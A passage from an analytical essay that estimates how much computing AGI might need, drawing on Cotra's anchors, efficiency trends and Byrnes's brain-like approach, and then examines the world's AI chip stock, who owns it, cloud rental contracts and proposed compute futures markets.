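Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected this approach in a December 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that measurements of one are almost useless for estimating the other. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that 10^13 operations a second would match a brain and that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010. Supercomputers did reach it by then, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also thought that AGI would come from methods nobody had invented yet, which would make the amount of computing it would need under 2020 methods irrelevant.

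Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written a partial answer two weeks earlier, arguing that the anchors were useful for setting bounds on the date even if they could not identify the year. This seems right for the upper bound. If evolution produced people with 10^41 FLOP, a much more directed search probably needs less. The anchors are less useful for the lower bound, because a method better than the brain's is possible.

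In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. Her assumption about how fast methods would improve has since turned out to be the most consequential error.

### How quickly the requirement falls

That improvement is hard to measure because researchers move to a new test once models score nearly full marks on the old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale, using the models that took more than one of them to work out how hard each test was. This allows old and new models to be compared even if they took different tests. The paper found that the computing needed to reach the same score falls about sixfold each year. At that rate the requirement halves in under five months, whereas Cotra had assumed two to three years.

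Patel and Han (2026) got a much lower figure from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on fairly easy tests. Better text had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year.

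Much of the gap comes from what each study measured. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, tested only pretraining, and had no access to the leading companies' unpublished methods. They also note that the main benefit of better model designs may have been to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small models cannot show. The estimate from Ho and colleagues covers finished models, but any rate measured across released models depends on the starting model. The rate will look faster if that model's developer wasted a lot of computing, as many people believe xAI did with Grok 3.

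Reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining account for part of the difference. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among downloadable models that were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models. Ivanov was unsure whether the leading companies' models follow the same pattern. In Anthropic's own figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

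These rates change Cotra's forecast a great deal. Suppose that 10^35 FLOP was right for the methods of September 2020, when she posted her draft. Six years of sixfold annual gains make each FLOP about 47,000 times as effective, so Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. That leaves a gap of about 2,300-fold. If training runs also keep growing 4.3-fold a year, the gap shrinks about 26-fold a year and closes in early 2029. With Patel and Han's rate, it closes in 2033. Both dates are well before 2050, but they depend on her 10^35, which could be wrong by many powers of ten.

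### What today's training runs buy

Forecasters can also extrapolate from existing models instead of the brain, by plotting capability against computing and extending the line until it reaches AGI. The data for this are better than the data on the brain, but still not good. Our World in Data found that the computing used to train notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would come in 2028 and one of 10^30 FLOP in 2031. However, Epoch AI has no figure for the computing used to train about half of the notable models, and many of those are among the newest and strongest.

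The estimate for Astra is at least plausible. 吕 reports that Astra was OpenAI's largest training project and that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining at its Stargate data centre in Texas. If each GPU was two and a half times as fast as an H100 and ran at 30% of its peak, 100,000 GPUs would take about 145 days to do 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. He gave a limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models, some of which were among the most capable at their release. As backslashN pointed out, this limit includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, but still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

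Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. If Fable 5.1 took under 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic nearly matched Astra with about a tenth of the computing, but Fable may have taken more. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that its predecessor, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Anthropic's newer methods would cut this to about 10^26. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next, larger model until January 2027, and Nesov expected that model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

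So methods are improving and computing is growing, and developers of the strongest models use both. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to better methods. On a logarithmic scale, the rates above, a sixfold gain from methods and a 4.3-fold gain from computing, give a slightly lower share of about 55%.

Capability has also been rising faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and the change came in April 2024, about when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have overestimated the computing needed to reach any later score.

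The weakest step in the extrapolation is choosing the endpoint, because no one knows what score AGI would get. A model can also score highly and still be poor at some ordinary job that no test covers. The method is most reliable for the near future, where it suggests that each tenfold increase in computing will bring a better model, but we cannot use it to predict which model will be AGI.

### Byrnes's brain in a basement

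All these extrapolations assume that AGI will come from current methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that it probably won't in a 2025 essay titled "Brain in a box in a basement". The title refers to an old scenario in which a small team builds a superintelligence out of sight.

Byrnes notes that people invented science and technology that evolution had never prepared them for. He infers that the brain has a general way of learning, carried out largely by the cortex, which looks much the same throughout. He thinks language models lack this ability and will not get it from more training. Once researchers discover how the cortex learns, he argues, a machine could use the same method with about as much computing as a brain, perhaps a handful of chips. He also expects little warning, and guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive system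 of this kind from one that far exceeded people.

The size of the human genome supports him. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or about 750 megabytes. The instructions for building a brain that can learn must fit into that, along with the instructions for the rest of the body, so they are much smaller than any leading language model. The lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP fails as a prediction about current methods, but it is good evidence that some method can work with about that much computing.

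However, a short program can be very hard to find, and researchers would need computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

By this formula, a basement team with as many researchers as a large company but a thousandth of its computing would progress about 22 times more slowly. The exponents describe work on current models, and Byrnes could fairly answer that experiments on a brain-like method would need little computing. But then large companies could run a great many of them, and if one worked, they could immediately try it on far more chips than the basement team had.

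The history of neural networks is also evidence against AGI arriving suddenly. They were somewhat useful for decades before they became very useful, and their developers kept finding that they worked better with more computing. A brain-like method could be an exception, but Byrnes has to explain why its early versions would look unimpressive until so late.

The progress of language models in 2026 weakens his claim that they are a dead end, but it is not evidence against a method that needs less computing. There is perhaps a 10% chance that the first AGI will come from a method that needs no more than a few hundred chips for training. That figure would rise sharply if a small system learned a wide range of new jobs from about as much experience as a person needs, even if it did the jobs badly.

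### What a falling requirement means for a buyer

If the computing needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a result that now takes 39,000 H100s running for 100 days (10^26 FLOP) would take 6,500 chips after one year and about 180 after three. Pooling strangers' computers would therefore be worthwhile only for a short time, because by the time someone had solved the technical problems of pooling 39,000 scattered chips, a single data centre could probably do the job with far fewer.

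The same fall makes a surprise easier, since a few hundred chips are harder for inspectors to track than tens of thousands. Plan A, one of the agreements backslashN had in mind, would also have developers publish their better methods. Another commenter on the same post concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause in development could not last as long.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended since June that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research into methods, even if training runs hardly grow.

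But better methods also help the companies with the most chips, as long as those companies know about the methods. If 39,000 chips are enough for AGI this year, a company with 400,000 could probably have built it earlier. As the number of chips needed falls, a small buyer becomes more likely to be able to build AGI eventually, but not much more likely to build it first. To be first, a small buyer would have to discover something the large companies had missed, or the large companies would have to choose to hold back.

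Developers seem about 20% likely to train the first AGI with less than 10^26 FLOP, 50% likely to use between 10^26 and 10^28, and 30% likely to need more. The 20% includes Byrnes's route. These figures are judgements, and they cover only the successful training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. The estimate of the compute needed should move down if a model trained with under 10^26 FLOP clearly beats Astra at most kinds of work, and up if the larger models of 2027 turn out to be only slightly better than those of 2026.

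The table converts each amount into H100s running for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, counting arithmetic only.

| If training AGI takes about as much as | FLOP | H100s for 100 days | What this implies for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime at Carlsmith's central speed, or Byrnes's new method | 10^24 or less | 390 or fewer | A small company could own the chips, so it would not need a market |
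| The upper limit Kaplan gives for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 39,000 | Renting matters most around here, because few can own this many chips |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 360,000 | The buyer needs more than all of Colossus 1 |
| About ten Astras | 10^28 | 3.9 million | Only the largest companies, or several together, could try |
| A brain-sized network trained by today's methods | 10^30 | 390 million | Money alone would not be enough, and the buyer would have to wait for better chips or methods |
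| Cotra's median, with the methods of 2020 | 10^35 | 39 trillion | Renting is irrelevant unless methods improve enormously |
| The whole of evolution | 10^41 | 4 × 10^19 | No buyer could ever do it |

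## Counting the world's AI computing and who controls it

Premise 3 is that a market could quickly assemble the computing AGI needs. The world had roughly 40 million H100-equivalents in operation in early December 2026. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 0.1% of that stock, and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's about 1%. Enough chips therefore exist, but whether a buyer could get them depends on who owns them and what the owners already use them for.

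### How analysts count chips

Chip companies rarely say exactly how many accelerators they have sold, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes each quarter's revenue from AI hardware, splits it among the chip models and divides each model's share by its price. If one model brought in $30 billion at $30,000 a chip, for example, Nvidia sold about a million of them. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, so the TPU count starts from Broadcom's accounts.

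The results are uncertain, with most of the 90% ranges spanning about a factor of two. Amazon's Trainium chips are the hardest to count. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for one Trainium model from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, based on sales volumes Amazon had disclosed. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36%. The count doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because most of the stock is less than two years old.

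Analysts cannot tell from sales figures where the chips went, so they also look for the data centres that house them. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof is visible in satellite images. Analysts can use the size of this equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and then how many chips that power would support. They check the result against building permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of these power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method misses many small sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing.

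### The stock and the largest site

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated the world's AI computing at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that the largest data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. According to a later Epoch AI count, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running by then.

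A figure for late 2026 requires some extrapolation. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the total, which makes the total about 4.5 million. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. At that rate the first three quarters of 2026 added 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million, so the number sold by the end of September was

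20 + 5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 42 million.

Allowing three months for installation, close to 40 million were running in early December.

Other recent data fit this estimate. Josh You reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about double Google's figure for the end of 2025, as the trend predicts. Li (2026) estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which would also turn 16 million into about 42 million. The estimate would be too high if Nvidia's sales slowed while customers waited for its next generation of chips, or if many chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of power. Anything from 30 to 50 million is plausible.

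The largest site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million. At 30% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Astra's training run in a month.

Colossus 2 has about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing. The largest site's share has hardly changed in a year. New Carlisle was growing quickly when the 300,000 figure came out, and Epoch AI's records of individual sites put it at 470,000 by 23 December 2025, which was also about 3%. Giant data centres have grown about as fast as the rest of the stock, so most of the world's AI computing is still outside the largest site.

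### Owners and countries

Ownership is much more concentrated than location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25%, mostly in its own TPUs. All but Meta are major cloud companies, which rent out part of what they own. A buyer seeking hundreds of thousands of chips would therefore have few sellers.

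Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing. That figure excludes the chips they rent abroad and the more than 100,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimate were smuggled into China in 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count by location and report that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The two figures for China differ in date and in what they count, so they need not match. On either measure, the United States government has authority over most of the machines that anyone could rent.

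### What the chips are doing

Epoch AI's median estimates are that, in December 2025, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips then running. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos and advertisements, run downloadable models or serve smaller AI companies.

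The five laboratories used well under half of the stock but most of the biggest sites. Epoch AI's records, which include expansions due by mid-November 2026, show nine data centres with at least 360,000 H100-equivalents each, enough for an Astra-sized run in 100 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or SpaceXAI is listed as a user of seven of them. Anyone else who wanted that much computing in one place would probably have to displace one of these companies.

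OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If the other four laboratories also split theirs evenly, the five together used about 3 million H100-equivalents for inference. Recommending videos is also mostly inference, so more than half of the world's AI computing probably runs finished models. The owners could switch many of these chips to training, but customers would immediately notice the loss of service.

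Idle time is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle periods and maintenance. Even 20% of the stock would be 8 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as a run of 10^28 FLOP needs. But most of this is not available for a long job. A chip under repair can't be used, and one that is idle at night may be busy by morning. Owners also can't lend out the capacity a chip wastes while waiting for data mid-task.

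Spare capacity may also be shrinking. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. So although some chips are idle, a forecaster should not assume that several million are available.

### Volunteers, Bitcoin miners and household devices

Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project in history. It reached its highest speed, 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It was then about 17 times faster than in January 2019, and faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. This growth is good evidence that volunteers can join quickly when they care about the purpose. Epoch AI calculates that a network this fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training used. About 8,100 H100s running at 30% of their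 peak would do the same work, and a data centre of that size would be minor today.

Bitcoin shows that payment can bring together a large amount of computing equipment owned by people who mostly do not know one another. Its miners compete for new coins by guessing numbers, putting each one through a fixed scrambling function and checking whether the result is low enough to win. The network makes about 943 × 10^18 guesses a second. Epoch AI estimates from a mining company's figures that the equipment needed for every 10^18 guesses a second costs $30 million, which puts the total at nearly $30 billion.

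None of the mining chips could train a model. Each has the scrambling function wired into its circuits, so it can't multiply decimal numbers, and it has almost no memory for parameters. Bitcoin is therefore only a guide to how much hardware a reward can attract. Anyone who offered a similar reward for AI would pay people to buy accelerators from the same manufacturers that supply the cloud companies. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $30 billion is about 11 days' worth.

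Miners do have electricity, which AI companies want. If the whole network were as efficient as that company's machines, at 15 joules per trillion guesses, it would draw about 14 gigawatts, as much as roughly 15 sites like Colossus 2. A miner with a grid connection can replace the mining machines with AI chips and keep using the same power supply.

Household graphics cards can only be counted roughly. Nvidia said in 2024 that more than 100 million computers had its RTX cards. If a typical card does 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s on AI work, about a thirtieth of an H100's speed, 100 million of them equal about 3.3 million H100s. That is less than a tenth of the computing power of the accelerators in data centres, and few owners would take part. If 1% of owners took part and ran their cards all day, they would supply the equivalent of 33,000 H100s, not quite enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

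Limited memory and slow connections reduce this further. Many of these cards have 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, so GPT-3's parameters alone would fill at least 44 of the 8-gigabyte ones. Sending 8 gigabytes takes about 18 minutes at 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed.

Phones are no better. More than four billion people own one, and at 10^12 FLOP/s each, four billion phones would match 4 million H100s. Few people would let a phone run hot and drain its battery during the day, so using phones only during eight hours of charging at night would reduce this to about 1.3 million. A phone also has only a few gigabytes of memory to spare.

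| Pool | Approximate size in H100s | Main obstacle to training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, December 2026 | 40 million | Owners and their customers already use most of them |
| Household graphics cards, if every owner took part | 3.3 million | Little memory and slow uploads |
| Phones, if every owner took part at night | 1.3 million | Very little memory, heat and slow uploads |
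| Folding@home at its 2020 peak | 8,100 | Slow connections and unreliable machines |
| Bitcoin's network | 0 | The chips can do only one calculation |

Homes now hold only a small part of the world's AI computing because AI companies have bought so many accelerators. The old belief that people's homes contain a vast reserve of computing is therefore out of date.

### How fast the stock can grow

If existing owners will not give up their chips, a buyer needs new ones. An accelerator contains a processor, usually made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and stacks of fast memory. Packaging joins them. A shortage at any stage holds up the whole chip. Huawei, for example, is short of memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of such memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

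The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about double the 2025 figure, with AI responsible for three quarters of the increase. It expected slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. AI's share of the increase equals an average power use of about 44 gigawatts, which requires 55 to 73 gigawatts of capacity if data centres run at the usual 60% to 80% of capacity.

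The 60 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis found already under construction would roughly cover this growth. Unless SemiAnalysis and the agency are counting very different things, either many of those projects will be late or the agency's projection is too low. The agency expects that some planned sites will never open, because projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grid can support.

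Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months. Companies avoid the wait by generating their own power at first, and they could also agree to use less at peak times. One study it cites found that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if new data centres reduced their use for about 22 hours a year.

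Construction is faster. At the quickest sites, the buildings, substations and cooling take about nine months, and installing the hardware takes another two or three. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had no working chips at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October. It passed half a million in April 2026. Most projects are slower, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to full operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years. A developer with a finished method for AGI but no machines would have to wait at least a year for a large site of its own.

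Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that the recent pace cannot last. Individual AI companies were spending three to four times more on hardware each year, while chip plants were expanding much more slowly. The plants made up the difference by making AI chips instead of other products. AI took about 20% of TSMC's output at the time, and on the existing trend it would have needed more than 100% by 2027. After that, AI companies could grow only as fast as the plants, unless they took over older chips from other users. Greenblatt thought taking over those chips could give a company a one-time increase in hardware of up to tenfold and keep the trend going for about two more years.

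The growth of new capacity has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. The leading laboratories can still grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking over chips that others now use, but only until none are left to take. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the running stock at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, they would be using all of it by the end of 2029.

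More spending could relax the limit by paying for more plants, but not quickly. Epoch AI estimates that once the laboratories have used up the existing stock, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI hardware every year. Starting from about $1 trillion, that would be possible only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster. For the next few years, anyone who suddenly needs several million more accelerators will have to take most of them from existing users.

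## Working out what a buyer could rent, how fast and at what price

An order for 190,000 H100s would take only about 0.5% of the world's AI computing. By the third quarter of 2026 chip companies were probably selling that much new capacity every two days. Even a buyer with enough money might not be able to rent it easily, though, because cloud companies have promised most of their capacity to other customers, often years ahead.

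### How cloud companies sell computing

Most large customers reserve accelerators for several years. The customer agrees to pay for a fixed number of chips whether or not it uses them, and the provider can borrow against that promise to buy the machines. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in Nvidia chips, disclosed when it went public in 2025 that such commitments brought in 96% of its 2024 revenue. Microsoft alone accounted for 62% of that year's revenue.

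On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time, but they usually pay more per hour and may find no chips available. Amazon also offers short reservations. In 2025 a customer could book a block of up to 64 servers (512 accelerators) for up to six months.

Spot capacity costs less because the owner can take it back. Amazon gives its spot customers two minutes' warning. An ordinary training run on thousands of these chips would stop each time the owner reclaimed some of them and have to restart from the last saved copy of the parameters.

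Customers who have reserved more computing time than they need can sublet the excess. The San Francisco Compute Company began this way. Its founders needed a large group of chips for a short time, but providers wanted a commitment of a year or more, so they rented out the time they could not use. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let strangers rent out their own machines, from a gaming computer to a rack in a data centre, at public prices. These marketplaces suit small jobs because the machines are in many different buildings.

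The leading laboratories rely mainly on long private contracts. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to pay Amazon $38 billion over seven years, and three months later it added $100 billion over eight years. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets in the United States, gives its preliminary understanding in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that undisclosed agreements between two parties account for most of the market's economic value.

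These private deals are sometimes quick. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, it expected to have the capacity within the month. So a buyer can get a very large site in weeks if an owner has finished building it and is willing to give it up, but few owners are in that position.

### Earlier attempts to build a market

People have tried to trade computing time since the 1960s. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a computer at Harvard. Users bid for particular hours with an artificial currency, and those with more important projects received more of it. Popular hours became expensive, which encouraged people to work at other times. The auction served a small group of users on one machine, so nobody had to compare hours on different computers.

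Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a more ambitious system in 1988, which they called "agoric" after the Greek word for a marketplace. Each program would have a budget from which it paid other programs for services and the computer's owner for processing time and memory. Programs that did useful work would earn enough to keep running. Researchers at Xerox later built an experimental system, Spawn, in which programs bid for time on idle office workstations. Spawn showed that such auctions could work, but the industry did not adopt them.

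In 2006 Sun Microsystems opened a service that charged a fixed price of $1 per hour for each processor. It had also planned an exchange where customers could trade those hours. Customers had to adapt their programs to Sun's operating system. The service attracted little business, and Sun stopped accepting new customers in 2008.

Amazon has had much more success with spot capacity, which it introduced in 2009. Customers named the most they would pay, and Amazon took a machine back when the spot price rose above that amount. But in 2011 researchers at the Technion in Israel found that Amazon had probably set most of the prices at random within a narrow range, rather than from customers' bids. In 2017 Amazon made prices change more gradually and stopped requiring bids. The service has lasted, but it is one seller's discount rather than an open market.

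Exchanges with competing sellers have done worse. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, opened one for processing and storage in 2015 and closed it the following year. Golem, a project to combine strangers' computers, raised about $8.6 million in less than half an hour in 2016 by selling digital tokens. Its first public version, in 2018, was for rendering computer graphics, which is easy to split among machines because each can draw a different part. Later projects use tokens to pay for AI training.

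A likely reason for the failures is that moving data and adjusting software could easily cost a customer more than it saved on the hourly price. The failures are weaker evidence about the present market, because AI developers spend far more on computing, and a 20% saving on a billion-dollar order would pay for a lot of engineering. Many of these developers also want the same few kinds of chip.

### Why a GPU-hour is a poor commodity

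Traders usually measure rented computing in GPU-hours, each being one chip for one hour. A GPU-hour can't be stored like a barrel of oil, because an hour in which a chip stands idle is lost. Traders therefore can't build up a reserve when rents are low and sell it during a shortage. The CFTC points to electricity as a precedent, since power companies also have to supply most of it at the moment customers use it.

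GPU-hours differ even when the chips have the same name, unlike electricity, which is the same whoever generates it. Nvidia sells the H100 both as a module with very fast links to neighbouring GPUs and as a slower card that fits into an ordinary server. The card is much less suitable for training a large model. Location also matters, because the customer's data may have to stay in a particular country.

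Reliability also affects what a rented chip is worth. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 51,000 GPU-hours. At the same failure rate, a job on 190,000 chips would stop about every 16 minutes. A provider that can replace a broken server in minutes therefore offers a much more valuable service than one that takes a day, even if both advertise H100s at the same price.

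Two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without either knowing it, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). The CFTC lists provider, region and contract structure among the factors that affect price. Its preliminary view is that computing may not yet be uniform enough, or traded often enough, to support a futures market like those for other commodities.

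Other markets have dealt with this by agreeing on a standard product and a place to deliver it. American natural gas futures, for example, use the price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that an advocacy group suggested Henry Hub to the regulator as one model. A computing standard would have to specify the chip, the network between chips and the permitted downtime, and several sellers would have to be able to supply exactly that. For a large training run, it would also have to require all the chips to be in one place. Few sellers could meet that condition, so the standard most useful to an AGI developer would probably have the thinnest market.

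### Futures on the rent of a chip

A futures contract lets a buyer and a seller fix a price now for a later date. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced plans for two contracts on the rent of Nvidia chips, one for the H100 and one for the newer B200. Under the terms in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month, and traders could choose any month up to three years ahead. The final price would come from indexes of hourly rents published by the company Silicon Data.

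Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s next June and buys 1,000 June contracts at $3 an hour. If the index finishes at $4, the developer receives

1,000 × 730 × ($4 − $3) = $730,000,

which roughly covers the increase in its rent. If the index finishes at $2, the developer pays out $730,000 but saves about as much on the rent. Either way, the exchange moves only money. A developer who could find no H100s to rent in June would have $730,000 and no machines on which to train a model.

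The protection is also imperfect. According to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, Silicon Data's indexes track on-demand prices, while large developers mostly pay privately negotiated rates. These prices can diverge, particularly in a shortage, when hourly customers pay more but long contracts stay at their old price.

Futures could still lead to more machines over several years. A data centre owner can sell futures to lock in its income. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) adds that lenders who accept GPUs as security could use futures to protect themselves if the chips lose value. With less to lose from falling rents, owners and lenders might pay for more construction. That would help a developer who needs chips in 2029 but do little for one who needs them next month.

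CME has several rivals. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, a note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026), mentions contracts planned by the price-data company Ornn and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* (2026) reports that Architect Financial Technologies has applied to open an American exchange for futures and options on computing costs. Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on events, already offers a similar product. CME's chief executive objected that his company faced a long review when Kalshi's product was already available (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026).

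American exchanges may list only contracts that traders cannot easily manipulate. The CFTC asked the public how to stop a cloud company from moving an index by changing its advertised price, or by shifting capacity to or from a marketplace whose trades count towards the index. The concern is realistic because five companies own most of the world's AI chips, and one of them could hold a large futures position while also influencing the rental price that determines its value.

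CME had hoped to begin trading its contracts on 5 October, but on 21 September the CFTC said they raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review to 9 November. By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). It is unclear whether the CFTC allowed the contracts after the review.

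Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* on 18 November that exchanges including Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval. Compute Desk plans to spend part of the money it raised on technology for physical delivery. Contracts that end in delivery would matter more to premise 3 than contracts settled in cash, because a developer could hold them until they expire and receive computing. The CFTC expects most contracts to settle in cash at first, because delivering computing would be difficult.

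### The rent for a training run

At 30% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime of learning, takes about 0.93 million GPU-hours. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the size of GPT-6 Astra's, takes about 463 million GPU-hours. A developer would need about 193,000 H100s to finish the larger run in 100 days, or 2,400 hours.

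The current rent is uncertain because so many deals are private. SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at about $2.35 an hour in March 2026. In January, Amazon was charging about $5 an hour for short reservations of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs up to $15 billion a year. If it covered only the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, the rent would be at most $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, but it also covers part of Colossus 2, so the true figure is lower.

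The economist Federico Bandi, whom the CFTC cites, estimated that the computing stock at the end of 2025 provided services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. Spread over the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by then, that is $2.45 to $7.40 an hour for each one. This range overlaps with the other figures, but it is only a rough check because it depends on assumptions about what the chips earn. The table uses $2.50 and $5 an hour.

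| Training run (FLOP) | GPU-hours | H100s for 100 days | Cost at $2.50 an hour | Cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.93 million | 390 | $2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| 10^26 | 93 million | 39,000 | $230 million | $460 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 463 million | 193,000 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion |

A well-funded startup could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, and many large companies and governments could afford the biggest run in the table. These prices leave out staff, data, storage and experiments. They also assume the developer can rent the chips for exactly 100 days at the usual rate, which becomes less realistic as the order grows.

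### What happens when the order is large

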